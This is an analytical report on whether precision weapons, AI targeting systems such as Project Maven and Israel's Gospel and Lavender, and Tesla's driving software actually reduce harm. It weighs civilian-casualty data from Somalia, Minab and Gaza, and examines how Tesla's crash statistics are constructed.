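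Strikes can also prevent deaths, which casualty counts don't include. A writer in War on the Rocks argues that officials who decide against a lawful strike should answer for the deaths of people terrorists then kill. The point is fair, but it applies to strikes of every kind. It would favour accurate weapons only where a less accurate strike was unacceptable. It also depends on evidence that strikes weaken the armed group, and Walsh and Schulzke report that scholars disagree about whether they do.

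Many new drone users have no older aircraft to replace. Schwartz, Chin and Bartos (2025) conclude in *How Drones Make Civil Wars Worse* that the spread of drones has made civil wars longer, deadlier and easier to start. If so, most of these users' strikes would not otherwise have happened, although the buyers may have cared more about low price than accuracy.

### Separating accuracy from policy

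The evidence suggests that accuracy and pilot safety made long campaigns outside declared wars acceptable to American leaders, and that the number of strikes then depended on politics. It is unknown how much of the growth in strikes since the 1990s is due to accuracy alone. Accuracy could explain much of the growth in strikes on individuals in towns, which would hardly make sense without it. It probably explains almost none of the increases in Yemen in 2017 and Somalia in 2025, because the weapons had barely changed.

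The most useful evidence would be records of the targets that commanders considered. If an air force noted every proposed target and why officers refused it, researchers could see whether officers refused fewer targets because of the risk to civilians after a more accurate weapon arrived, provided the rules stayed the same. The evidence would be stronger if the weapon reached some units a year before others, allowing a comparison like the one between patrol officers and sergeants for Tasers in Chicago. Researchers could also use the records to check whether strikes had risen because software was finding more targets, which can happen without any gain in accuracy. Armed forces keep much of this information but rarely release it.

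Models can only suggest what to look for. *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a doctoral dissertation that RAND published, uses game theory to study a confrontation between major powers over a third country. In that confrontation, autonomous weapons could make war more likely by improving the chance of winning, lowering the economic cost of fighting or raising its political benefits. The dissertation treats none of these effects as guaranteed.

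### More accurate nuclear bombs

The same argument exists for nuclear weapons, which have not been used in war since 1945. The B61-12 is an American nuclear bomb with a guided tail kit, and its production finished around the end of 2024. Outside experts estimate its maximum yield at about 50 kilotons, equivalent to 50,000 tonnes of TNT. One of the older bombs it replaces could reach about 360 kilotons.

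A more accurate nuclear weapon can destroy the same target with a lower yield. The blast pressure at a given distance depends roughly on the yield divided by the cube of the distance, so if the typical miss halves, a bomb with an eighth of the yield puts the same pressure on the target. The smaller bomb flattens only about a quarter of the area and usually produces less fallout. Supporters conclude that a president who had to use such a weapon would kill far fewer people.

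"Fewer" is relative, because 50 kilotons is still more than three times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Accurate weapons have not fully replaced large ones either. The United States has since begun making the B61-13, which has the same guidance and a yield of about 360 kilotons.

Opponents worry that a smaller, more accurate bomb makes nuclear war more thinkable. James Cartwright, a retired general who had commanded American nuclear forces, said in a 2015 television interview that lower yield and less fallout could make some presidents see the weapon as more usable. Walsh and Schulzke mention the widespread view that nuclear weapons have prevented wars by making them hugely destructive. Anything that makes first use seem less destructive could weaken that restraint, and the other side might answer a small bomb with a large one.

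Supporters reply that a believable threat makes nuclear use less likely. If Russia thought the United States had only enormous nuclear weapons, it might use a small one and expect no nuclear response. The Pentagon's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review made this case for low-yield weapons in general, saying they would raise the threshold for nuclear use.

A bomb that kills 75% fewer people lowers expected harm only if it raises the likelihood of nuclear use less than fourfold, and only if the first explosion does not lead to others. Nobody can estimate how much the likelihood changes. Older versions of the B61 have had settings well below one kiloton for decades and no president has used them, which slightly weakens the case that low yields tempt leaders. But those bombs were less accurate, and no war since 1945 has tested either side's claim.

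## Has AI targeting made strikes safer?

AI targeting software finds, ranks or recommends targets from surveillance data for people to approve. It is meant to improve the early steps of a strike, choosing a target and judging who is there, which better guidance does not affect. Researchers outside the armed forces have found no good evidence that it makes each strike safer for civilians. It does help armed forces find targets faster, which can raise the number of strikes and cut the time officers spend checking each one.

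The safety claim comes mainly from the companies that sell the software and the governments that buy it. Palantir, the American company behind the Pentagon's main targeting system, said in November 2026 that its technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). The US government made much the same argument in a 2018 paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons.

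Commanders tend to stress speed. Admiral Brad Cooper, who runs US Central Command, said in March 2026 that AI tools let American leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react" (quoted in O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). That is a claim about winning, and it would be true even if strikes killed as many bystanders as before.

AI targeting could still plausibly make strikes safer. Software doesn't get tired, as an analyst does after watching drone video for six hours. At El Buur in Somalia, the analysts could not agree how many people were in the truck, and a reliable automatic count might have led them to wait. Software could also show an officer the target, the no-strike list and last month's satellite photograph on one screen. It is hard to establish whether it has done any of this in practice.

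### What Maven does

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to process more surveillance footage than its analysts could watch. Google, the first big technology partner, left in 2018 after protests over the work, and Palantir replaced it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis that Airwars published with The Intercept, describes the project's two main parts.

The first part is computer vision. Contractors train algorithms on large numbers of images and video clips to pick out vehicles, people and buildings, and the military then runs them on live footage. The second part, the Maven Smart System, shows feeds from drones, radar and satellites alongside written reports on one display.

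The software marks an object in the footage, matches it with the military's other information about that place, and presents it as a point of interest to an analyst, who decides whether to propose it as a target. Planners then choose a weapon, with suggestions from the software, and a commander approves or refuses the strike. More recently, the military has connected Maven to Claude, Anthropic's language model, which speeds up the processing. Claude helps to identify points of interest but does not create targets itself, according to The New York Times (2026).

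People using Maven still decide who the target is, how many civilians the strike may kill and whether to go ahead. Maven would therefore fall outside the autonomous weapons treaty that governments were discussing in November 2026, because the UN definition covers only systems that both select a target and strike it. But the software influences what people look at, and an officer who sees a building already marked on the screen may assume that somebody has checked it.

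The journalist Katrina Manson, author of *Project Maven* (2026), reports that the system's first models detected objects correctly less than 30% of the time in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10%. American officials gave Bloomberg a similar figure for desert such as western Iraq, and snow, thick foliage and decoys also make detection harder (Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*). Even so, the number of users has more than quadrupled since 2024, and the Pentagon is making the system a permanent programme across the armed forces.

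### Somalia before and after Maven

According to Manson, Maven reached Baledogle, a Somali air base where American special forces worked, in December 2017. Shabibi compared the two years before that month with the two years after, using Airwars's records of alleged American strikes. Airwars draws heavily on local reports, which is an advantage here because a comparison of official figures could be distorted. Experts cited by The Intercept (2020) said looser strike rules may have led the military to count more civilians as combatants.

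| Somalia | Two years before December 2017 | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

The minimum number of civilian deaths more than tripled from the first period to the second, mostly because there were more strikes. It would have been about 60 in the second period if only the number of strikes had changed, and about 33 if only deaths per strike had changed.

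The rise in harm per strike is less certain. The first period had only 64 strikes, so a gap like 1 in 7 versus 1 in 5 would appear about a quarter of the time even if the risk per strike had not changed. Deaths per strike are even noisier, because a single strike that kills many people can move the average.

The timing is a bigger problem, because Donald Trump had loosened the strike rules in Somalia nine months before Maven arrived. The number of strikes began to climb that July, so the effect of the looser rules is split between the "before" and "after" periods. Shabibi adds that the military began using private contractors more. He accepts that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so it is nearly impossible to draw firm conclusions about AI's part in civilian deaths.

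He found no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, and the figures support that finding. The Intercept's headline, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, is accurate about the timing, but it suggests that AI caused the rise, which the figures don't support.

Maven may have made strikes in Somalia safer, but this seems unlikely. After the near-certainty rule took effect in Pakistan, deaths per strike fell by 77%. If dropping the rule in Somalia had the opposite effect, deaths per strike should have risen more than fourfold, but they rose by about a third. Maven could explain the gap, though it often failed to detect objects at all, even after its makers had trained it on thousands of hours of Somali footage. A simpler explanation is that the rules mattered less in Somalia than in Pakistan, or that early Maven made little difference either way.

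During the 2019 raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. One of the men inside, Barakat, told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

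If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle and the strike was still a disaster. Without the software, the three men would probably have driven past, so in this case better detection led to an extra strike.

In February 2024, officials said for the first time that Maven had helped pick targets in particular strikes. The statement came after American aircraft hit sites in Iraq and Syria in response to a drone attack in Jordan. Local reports said up to three civilians were killed, and the Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, according to Airwars.

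### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Airwars (2026) reconstructed the attack from the accounts of survivors, relatives and local media. The school had just announced that it was closing because of the war, and staff were phoning parents to come for their children. One teacher, Nasim Neyestani, had started calling on her own initiative, and the parents of 14 of her 22 pupils arrived in time. Staff told her to take the other eight to the prayer room, where they thought the children would be safer. A missile hit the prayer room and killed Neyestani and all eight pupils.

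Airwars identified 157 of the dead by name, at least 123 of them children aged 13 or younger, and gives 168 as the upper limit. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths in the days after the strike, and Iran's foreign minister told the UN Human Rights Council that more than 175 pupils and teachers had died (*School strike 'calculated' assault by US*). In April the local prosecutor lowered the official toll to 156, including an unborn baby. The lower figures are more reliable because two separate lists of names agree almost completely.

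Munitions experts identified fragments at the site as parts of a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile that no other country in the war is known to have. The school building had belonged to the Revolutionary Guard naval base next door until it was walled off between 2013 and 2016. American officers had put the school on their target list based on outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, the military's intelligence service, according to the preliminary findings reported by TIME (2026). The strike was apparently accurate, in that the missiles hit the target the officers had chosen.

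Public information was enough to identify the building as a school. Reuters found its website, which had dozens of photographs of the children, and its entry in a local business listing (The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*). Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch.

The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, but American officials described some of its findings to journalists in September, according to *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The investigators reportedly blamed flawed intelligence, old images and too much reliance on AI. An American analyst had noticed the changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system not linked to the main military intelligence database. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent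 information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence.

The public learned of these findings from unnamed officials, and the official position has hardly changed. Ten days after the strike, Pete Hegseth said that no nation took greater care to avoid civilian casualties (PBS News Hour). Trump said that Iran was probably responsible. In May, Cooper told Congress that the strike "correlated" with an American one but described the site as an active military base. An American official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

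In September a UN fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime in Minab by launching an "indiscriminate attack" that killed civilians. The mission had written to Washington three times without a reply (Shalev (2026), *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). It also accused the Iranian government of crimes against humanity for killing protesters, so it is hard to dismiss as friendly to Tehran (Global Issues (2026), *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians*). "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. A court would probably ask what the officers should have known, and the analyst's 2019 note and the school's website would count against them.

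It is unclear how much Maven contributed to the mistake. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems largely did what their makers had programmed them to do, and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. On this view, a person made the decision and humans are responsible for it. Similar mistakes also happened before Maven. In 1999 an American bomber destroyed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people because the CIA had relied on old maps. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine officer, told Reuters that Central Command would have had a longstanding list of Iranian targets, so the school may have been on it before Maven existed.

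The reported finding about Central Command's staff is still serious, because if they believed the software was looking for stale information, they had a reason to look less hard themselves. That would be an especially bad case of risk compensation, since by Palantir's account the software was not doing that check. The command had also lost all but one of its 16 civilian-protection advisers. Minab counts against the claim that the AI the military was using in 2026 catches human mistakes. It does not prove that AI made the strikes on Iran deadlier, because the same old record could have led to the same missile strike without AI.

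### How fast targets appear

The campaign in Iran struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. Maven supported the campaign, but the Pentagon has not published how many of the targets the software found or ranked, so the 13,000 cannot all be counted as AI strikes.

The Israeli military has an AI system called Habsora, or "the Gospel", that recommends buildings and other sites to strike. Aviv Kochavi, who led the military until January 2023, told the news site Ynet later that year that the army used to produce 50 targets in Gaza in a year. In the war of May 2021, he said, the system produced 100 in a day, and the army attacked half of them.

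*A mass assassination factory* (Yuval Abraham, 2023), an article in the magazine +972, gives the Israeli military's figures for targets struck in each war. The daily rates below are those figures divided by the number of days.

| Campaign | Targets struck | Days | Targets a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaza, 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | about 190 |
| Gaza, 2014 | 5,266–6,231 | 51 | about 100–120 |
| Gaza, 2021 (with AI) | about 1,500 | 11 | about 140 |
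| Gaza, October–November 2023 (with AI) | about 15,000 | 35 | about 430 |
| Iran, February–March 2026 (with AI) | about 13,000 | about 30 | about 430 |

Israel struck fewer targets a day in 2021, when it had the Gospel, than in 2012, when it did not (third row). The Israeli government's aim changed in 2023, after Hamas killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October. The software made it easier to sustain the faster campaign that followed, but the government decided to fight it. Kochavi's comparison also exaggerates the software's effect because it sets a peacetime year against a wartime day.

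A high pace of strikes doesn't require AI. In 1991 the coalition flew roughly 1,000 strike sorties a day against Iraq, but it needed an enormous staff to plan them. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Emelia Probasco, 2024) reported that an American army corps using Maven could match the output of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with about 20 people instead of about 2,000.

If 20 people work 12 hours each and handle 1,000 targets, each target gets a little over 14 minutes of one person's attention. With 2,000 people, each would get 24 hours. Some of that saving is real, because software does the searching and sorting. But if the software cannot check the targets, people still have to, because they need that check to distinguish a school from a barracks. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators now have exceedingly little time to review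 a target and that mistakes will follow.

Time pressure may have had little to do with the error in Minab on the opening day of the war in Iran, because planners had had years to prepare that day's targets. It matters more later in a war, once the prepared list runs out and officers must approve new targets as they appear.

The most detailed claims about hurried checks come from Gaza. *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024) draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about a system of that name, which rated how likely people were to belong to an armed group. The officers said that it had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war, that the army knew it was wrong about 10% of the time, and that some officers spent around 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. If these figures are right, the list wrongly included up to about 3,700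 people, and a 20-second check would have caught very few of them.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether somebody is one. It said its information systems are tools for analysts, who must examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the legal requirements. It has also described the Gospel as a system that makes recommendations which a person must then match. Its critics and spokesmen therefore agree that a person approves every target, but disagree about how much that person does before approving it.

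Gaza has the same complication as Somalia. Abraham's sources also said that the army let officers kill 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a junior militant. A rule like that would lead to many deaths however the army found its targets, so the rise in deaths cannot be attributed to software alone.

Generating targets faster probably adds the most strikes in campaigns that a shortage of targets would otherwise have slowed. A commander who runs out of targets has to stop, or at least think about what the bombing is for. By July, Cooper had told Washington that even in Iran the list of targets "had been mostly exhausted", according to sources O'Connor cites. Feldstein complains that American leaders had by then confused the number of targets struck with progress towards winning. That confusion would also explain why those in charge had little reason to slow down.

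### Checking targets with more AI

Central Command has responded to Minab by adding AI that verifies intelligence. This is sensible in principle, because the information that would have saved the school already existed. A useful tool would compare each target's file with recent satellite images, search the internet for the address, and check every intelligence database, including the one that held the analyst's 2019 note. Software can do that for thousands of targets in a night.

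Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that, in his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. AI that copies how the military already works can speed up such mistakes. He added that armed forces rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so suppliers don't build them.

False alarms may be the main practical difficulty. Suppose one in 500 targets on a list of 13,000 is out of date, or 26 in all. A tool that catches 80% of them will find 21 and miss five. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the current targets, officers will get about 670 warnings, of which only one in 32 is real. Tired officers under pressure to work quickly could easily start dismissing the warnings without checking them.

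The Pentagon could test such a tool without waiting for another strike on a school. Its analysts could plant errors in old target lists and measure how many the tool finds and how many good targets it wrongly flags. They should then give the same lists to officers with and without the tool. Officers who trust it may check less carefully, so the test should measure how many bad targets get past both the officer and the tool. Minab itself would make a poor test case, because everyone who builds these tools now knows the answer.

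A test on old lists cannot show what happens to people on the ground. To learn that, the military would have to record which strikes used the tool, send someone to investigate afterwards, and compare them with strikes on similar targets that did not use it. Introducing the tool in one command a year before another would help. The investigations would also have to be more thorough than the one Cooper described to Congress in May. Over a weekend, he said, he and his staff looked into 39 reported incidents of civilian harm in Iran and concluded that 38 did not involve American weapons.

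Somalia would suit a second comparison, because American strikes there are frequent and today's Maven is a different product from the one that arrived in 2017. But Africa Command still withholds its casualty estimates. After its strike on 29 November 2026, it announced little more than the location, about 75 miles north-west of Mogadishu (*US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*).

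## What do carmakers' safety figures measure?

A crash rate for partial automation depends on the car and the roads where the driver chose to switch the software on, as well as on how well the software and its supervising driver perform together. In the best-known example, Tesla reports that cars with its driving software on go eight times as far between serious crashes as the average American vehicle, and about twice as far as Teslas driven by hand on the same types of road. The software probably accounts for some of that twofold gap, but nobody outside the company can tell how much.

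### How Tesla gets to eight times

According to Electrek, by mid-2026 Tesla was reporting one major collision per 5.3 million miles with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, switched on, and one per 660,000 miles for the average US driver.

Tesla counts a collision as major when it sets off an airbag or another single-use restraint. The cars report these events automatically. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the software was on at any point in the five seconds before impact, whoever was to blame. For mileage, Tesla counts the miles customers drove with FSD on.

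Tesla calculates the American average differently. It takes the government's estimate of miles driven by all vehicles, including lorries and motorcycles, and divides it by the number of vehicles in police-reported crashes where at least one passenger vehicle needed towing.

Tesla also publishes rates for its own cars driven manually. The table uses the counts in Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (February 2026).

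| Comparison group | Miles per major collision | FSD's 5.3 million miles as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| All US vehicles | about 660,000 | 8.0 |
| Teslas driven by hand, no active safety features | about 855,000 | 6.2 |
| Teslas driven by hand, active safety features on | about 2.2 million | 2.4 |

The cars in the middle row are mostly early Teslas that never had active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. The last row is the relevant one for somebody deciding whether to switch FSD on in a modern Tesla, and Tesla itself calls the comparison within its own fleet the most valid one. Its executives have preferred to cite larger figures. In July 2025 the finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, told investors that a car on FSD was "10x safer".

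### Airbags, tow trucks and old cars

Tesla counts airbag crashes for its own cars, but the American average counts crashes that end with a tow truck. These are usually less severe, so the average includes many crashes that Tesla would not count. Marco Benedetti, a former statistician at the federal road-safety regulator, redid the comparison for Reuters using airbag crashes on both sides. Tesla's advantage fell from tenfold to about threefold, according to the Reuters investigation republished by Carrier Management (2026). Benedetti did not conclude that FSD was three times safer, because the comparison still had other flaws.

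One of these is the age of the cars. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average American vehicle 12.8, and most carmakers added emergency braking and blind-spot warnings in the years between. The age gap should also make Tesla look safer, though the size of the effect is hard to estimate. If Benedetti's correction also applies to the newer figures, the average American vehicle has an airbag crash about every 2 million miles, almost the same as a Tesla driven by hand with its safety features on. Newer cars have more airbags that can deploy, which may hide part of their advantage.

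Drivers differ as well. Tesla owners are concentrated between the ages of 50 and 70, and drivers of that age crash less than the very young or the very old. People who pay for FSD may also differ from other Tesla owners in ways Tesla does not publish data on.

Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the software was active within the five seconds before impact. If FSD steers towards a barrier and the driver takes over six seconds before hitting it, Tesla records a crash in manual driving. The regulator's reporting rule uses a 30-second window. Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of automated vehicles, points out in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that people can need much longer than five seconds to respond to an unexpected danger. But 30 seconds is probably too long for a fair crash rate, since a driver can switch the software off, cross two junctions and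 then hit somebody entirely by their own mistake. Tesla could publish the rate for both windows.

Very severe crashes can also destroy the equipment that reports them. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla said it had received no data. These missing crashes lower Tesla's reported crash rate relative to the national average. They matter less when comparing two groups of Teslas, because crashes in manual driving can destroy the equipment too.

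A few choices in the comparison put Tesla at a disadvantage. The regulator estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, and those crashes are missing from the American average. The total for all vehicles also includes miles driven by heavy lorries but excludes crashes in which only a lorry needed towing. These effects are probably small compared with the threefold difference between airbag and tow-away crashes.

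### Software that does nothing

Motorways have few junctions and no oncoming traffic, so drivers crash less often per mile there than on other roads. Suppose some driving software has no effect on crashes, so with or without it, cars have 0.2 serious crashes per million miles on motorways and 1.0 on other roads. Drivers cover 100 million miles with the software on and 100 million by hand, but they mostly use the software on motorways.

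| | Motorway miles | Crashes there | Other miles | Crashes there | Miles per crash, all roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software on | 95 million | 19 | 5 million | 5 | 4.2 million |
| Driving by hand | 30 million | 6 | 70 million | 70 | 1.3 million |

The useless software looks more than three times safer.

Tesla's older system, Autopilot, came close to this pattern. Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, used a study of 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot. Drivers did 93% of their Autopilot miles on roads with a speed limit of 55 miles an hour or more, which he treated as motorways, but only 30% of their other miles. A separate American study of about 3,500 drivers showed that crashes were 2.01 times as frequent per mile off the motorway. Those drivers did 28% of their miles on motorways, so Goodall estimated what Autopilot's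 rate would be with that mix of roads:

adjusted rate = reported rate × (0.28 + 0.72 × 2.01) / (0.93 + 0.07 × 2.01)

For the first quarter of 2021, adjusting for the mix of roads raised Autopilot's rate from 23.9 to 38.6 crashes per 100 million miles. The rate for driving by hand with safety features on rose only from 48.8 to 49.5, because those miles already had a typical mix of roads. Averaged over 11 quarters, the adjustment reduced Autopilot's advantage from 43% fewer crashes to 10% fewer. Adjusting for the age of Tesla owners raised the estimated crash rates by a further 11% or so.

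The 10% depends heavily on the assumed gap in crash rates between motorways and other roads. In Tesla's later data, hand-driven Teslas have about 3.5 times as many major collisions per mile off the motorway as on it. With 3.5 in place of 2.01, Goodall's method would give Autopilot about a third more crashes than driving by hand. The two sources define motorways differently, so that result isn't reliable either, but it shows that the raw 43% is weak evidence.

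### Tesla's own figures by road type

FSD works on city streets, so its miles are less skewed toward highways. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of evidence the company prepared for European regulators, gives miles driven and major collisions in North America from January to October 2025. The rates below are collisions per million miles. The manually driven cars had active safety features.

| Type of road | Share of FSD miles | Share of hand-driven miles | FSD rate | Hand-driven rate |
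|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 63% | 46% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Major through road | 11% | 10% | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Main street in town | 22% | 33% | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| Local street | 4% | 11% | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| All roads | 100% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.51 |

Over all roads, FSD's rate of major collisions is 2.5 times lower than that of people driving by hand. On the same mix of roads as FSD, people driving by hand would have had about 750 major collisions over FSD's 1.9 billion miles. FSD had 382, about half as many. The mix of roads therefore explains much less of FSD's advantage than it did of Autopilot's.

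Adjusting for road type does not remove differences within each type. Tesla acknowledges that it does not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the driving, and that its comparisons are not causal estimates. Drivers can switch FSD off in fog, at a confusing junction or near a school. For these choices to explain the whole remaining gap, the miles driven by hand would have to be about twice as dangerous as FSD miles on the same type of road. That is a large difference, but it could occur because drivers can choose from minute to minute.

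### The 40% that came from missing miles

In May 2016 a driver using Tesla's Autopilot died in a crash in Williston, Florida. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, investigated and reported in January 2017 that the crash rate of Tesla's cars had dropped by almost 40% after Tesla installed Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers. Electrek reported that the rate fell from 1.3 to 0.8 airbag crashes per million miles. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, publicised the figure on Twitter.

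The figure compared the crash rate over all miles driven before Autosteer was installed with the rate over all miles driven afterwards, whether or not Autosteer was on. NHTSA did not publish the number of crashes or miles. A statistics firm in Maryland asked for the data in February 2017 and sued for it that June. The government argued that releasing the data would harm Tesla's competitive position, but handed it over in November 2018.

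*NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (Quality Control Systems Corp., 2019) examines data on 43,781 cars, which had 86 airbag crashes over 65 million miles before Autosteer was installed and 192 over 236 million miles afterward. Many of the cars had no recorded mileage for when Autosteer was installed.

If a car's last mileage reading before Autosteer was installed was 2,000 and the next was 10,000, NHTSA left out the 8,000 miles in between because it could not assign them to either period. It still counted the crashes, so the missing miles raised the crash rate. Most of those miles belonged to cars with very little recorded mileage before Autosteer, so leaving them out inflated the "before" rate more than the "after" rate and made the later rate look like an improvement.

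Only 5,714 cars had exact readings for both periods. Their rate rose by 59%, from 0.76 to 1.21 airbag crashes per million miles. Tesla objected that the firm had discarded all the other cars, according to Autocar's *Tesla Autosteer ability to reduce accidents challenged by report*. This is a fair objection to the 59%, which comes from 13% of the cars. The firm added the caution "if these data are to be believed", and its statistical model gave the odd result that driving more miles made a crash less likely. But Tesla's objection does not support the 40%, which depended on leaving out miles.

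Quality Control Systems also cited a study of insurance records, which found 13% fewer collision claims for Model S cars with Autopilot enabled and no significant change in other kinds of claim.

NHTSA had already distanced itself from its figure by May 2018, when Tesla cited it after another fatal crash. The agency called it a "cursory comparison" that "did not assess the effectiveness of this technology", according to Insurance Journal (2018). NHTSA said it was reviewing the 2019 report "with interest", according to Autocar Pro's *Tesla safety rating labelled 'implausible' in new report*.

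### Changes of method

In January 2023 Tesla revised its past quarterly safety reports, saying it had found duplicate crashes, crashes in which no restraint had deployed, and faulty mileage records. It also merged its two groups of cars driven without Autopilot, those with active safety features on and those without. For the first quarter of 2021, the rate for the group with safety features on had been 48.8 crashes per 100 million miles. The new combined rate was 101.6, almost exactly the old figure for the group without them. Autopilot's apparent advantage in that quarter rose from a factor of 2.0 to a factor of 4.7.

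The merger should have had the opposite effect. Emergency braking switches itself on at the start of every drive, so cars with safety features on should have dominated the combined group. Goodall (2023), in *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates*, considered several explanations, including unreported data, but could not confirm any.

Most of the changes Tesla made in November 2025 were improvements. It took Autopilot's motorway miles out of its headline figure, which then fell from ten times safer to seven times safer, and separated motorways from other roads. It now publishes counts of miles and collisions, so outsiders can repeat some of the arithmetic. But it still compares airbag crashes with tow-away crashes.

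### Why Tesla thinks the gap is real

Tesla's best argument is that FSD has fewer collisions on every type of road, in a comparison between cars that have the same sensors and record crashes in the same way. The change over time also supports Tesla's case. Off the motorway, FSD's rate of major collisions fell by 41% between 2024 and 2025, while the rate for hand-driven cars fell by only 3%. The miles driven with FSD there grew more than fivefold over the same period. If drivers had been saving FSD for easy stretches, its collision rate should have risen as they used it more widely.

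The trend does not show that the whole twofold gap is real, because a product can improve even if the comparison favoured it from the start. On motorways, where most FSD miles are driven, the rate rose by 17%, though that could easily be chance.

Tesla also reports that emergency braking activates 74% to 84% less often with FSD on, and that its monitoring system detects signs of fatigue a third as often on motorways. Both findings are consistent with a real benefit, but they have the same weakness as the crash rates, because drivers choose when to use the software.

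The European road tests add very little evidence. Tesla's engineering drivers covered 793,000 miles with no collision that the company blamed on FSD. At the rate for manually driven Teslas in North America, ordinary owners would have had 0.4 major collisions over that distance, so a clean record is unsurprising.

In an email to Swedish regulators, a Tesla manager said FSD could save 32,000 lives, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof*. That number is based on FSD-equipped Teslas replacing every vehicle in the United States, including motorcycles and freight lorries, and on each Tesla being at least seven times safer than the vehicle it replaces. The Swedish agency said it would "look behind headline figures".

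### Federal investigations and redacted reports

In October 2025, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of 2.88 million Teslas with FSD after reports that cars had run red lights or driven into oncoming lanes. The investigation started with 58 reports covering 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to Sina's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). NHTSA completes this stage before deciding whether to pursue a recall. The investigation was still open in late May 2026, one of four active investigations into FSD and Autopilot. Another covers at least nine incidents, one of them fatal, in which FSD failed in fog, sun glare or other poor visibility.

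In October 2026 the agency also began reviewing a petition about Tesla's robotaxis speeding in school zones (NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026)).

These inquiries look for defects and do not measure crash rates. FSD could run red lights in a way that justifies a recall and still crash less often than human drivers. The 14 crashes cannot show whether FSD crashes less often, because they come from complaints and reports, with no count of the miles driven.

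In June 2026, two Democratic senators, Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal, asked NHTSA whether it had ever checked Tesla's safety claims or requested the data behind them. Their letter, published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), set a deadline of 6 July. The agency said it was reviewing the letter, according to Claims Journal's *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data* (2026).

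Carmakers must report certain crashes involving driver assistance to NHTSA, but not how many miles their customers drive with it. The senators want the agency to require mileage, road type and driving conditions as well. They also asked why it lets Tesla redact the details of its reports as confidential business information, which they say no other company regularly does. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) used these redacted records to report three more deaths.

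The software can be "engaged" in a crash without having caused it. A Tesla Model 3 drove into a family's home in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. Federal crash investigators found that the driver had overridden the software by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. If more crash descriptions were public, researchers could separate cases like this one from those in which the software failed, and Tesla might well benefit.

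### Data that would settle it

Tesla could narrow the uncertainty with records it already has. For each crash, researchers would need the road, the weather, the time of day, the severity, and how long before impact the software was last on. For a sample of ordinary miles, they would need the road, the weather, the time of day, and whether the software was on. They could then compare crash rates with and without the software on similar miles, ideally driven by the same people. Waymo partly does this when it compares its driverless taxis with human drivers on similar roads in the same cities.

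Tesla could also publish the number of deaths. It leaves them out because a car's sensors don't record whether anyone died, but it already has to report known deaths to NHTSA. FSD had covered 8.2 billion miles by February 2026, more than enough to compare its fatal crash rate with that of other new cars.

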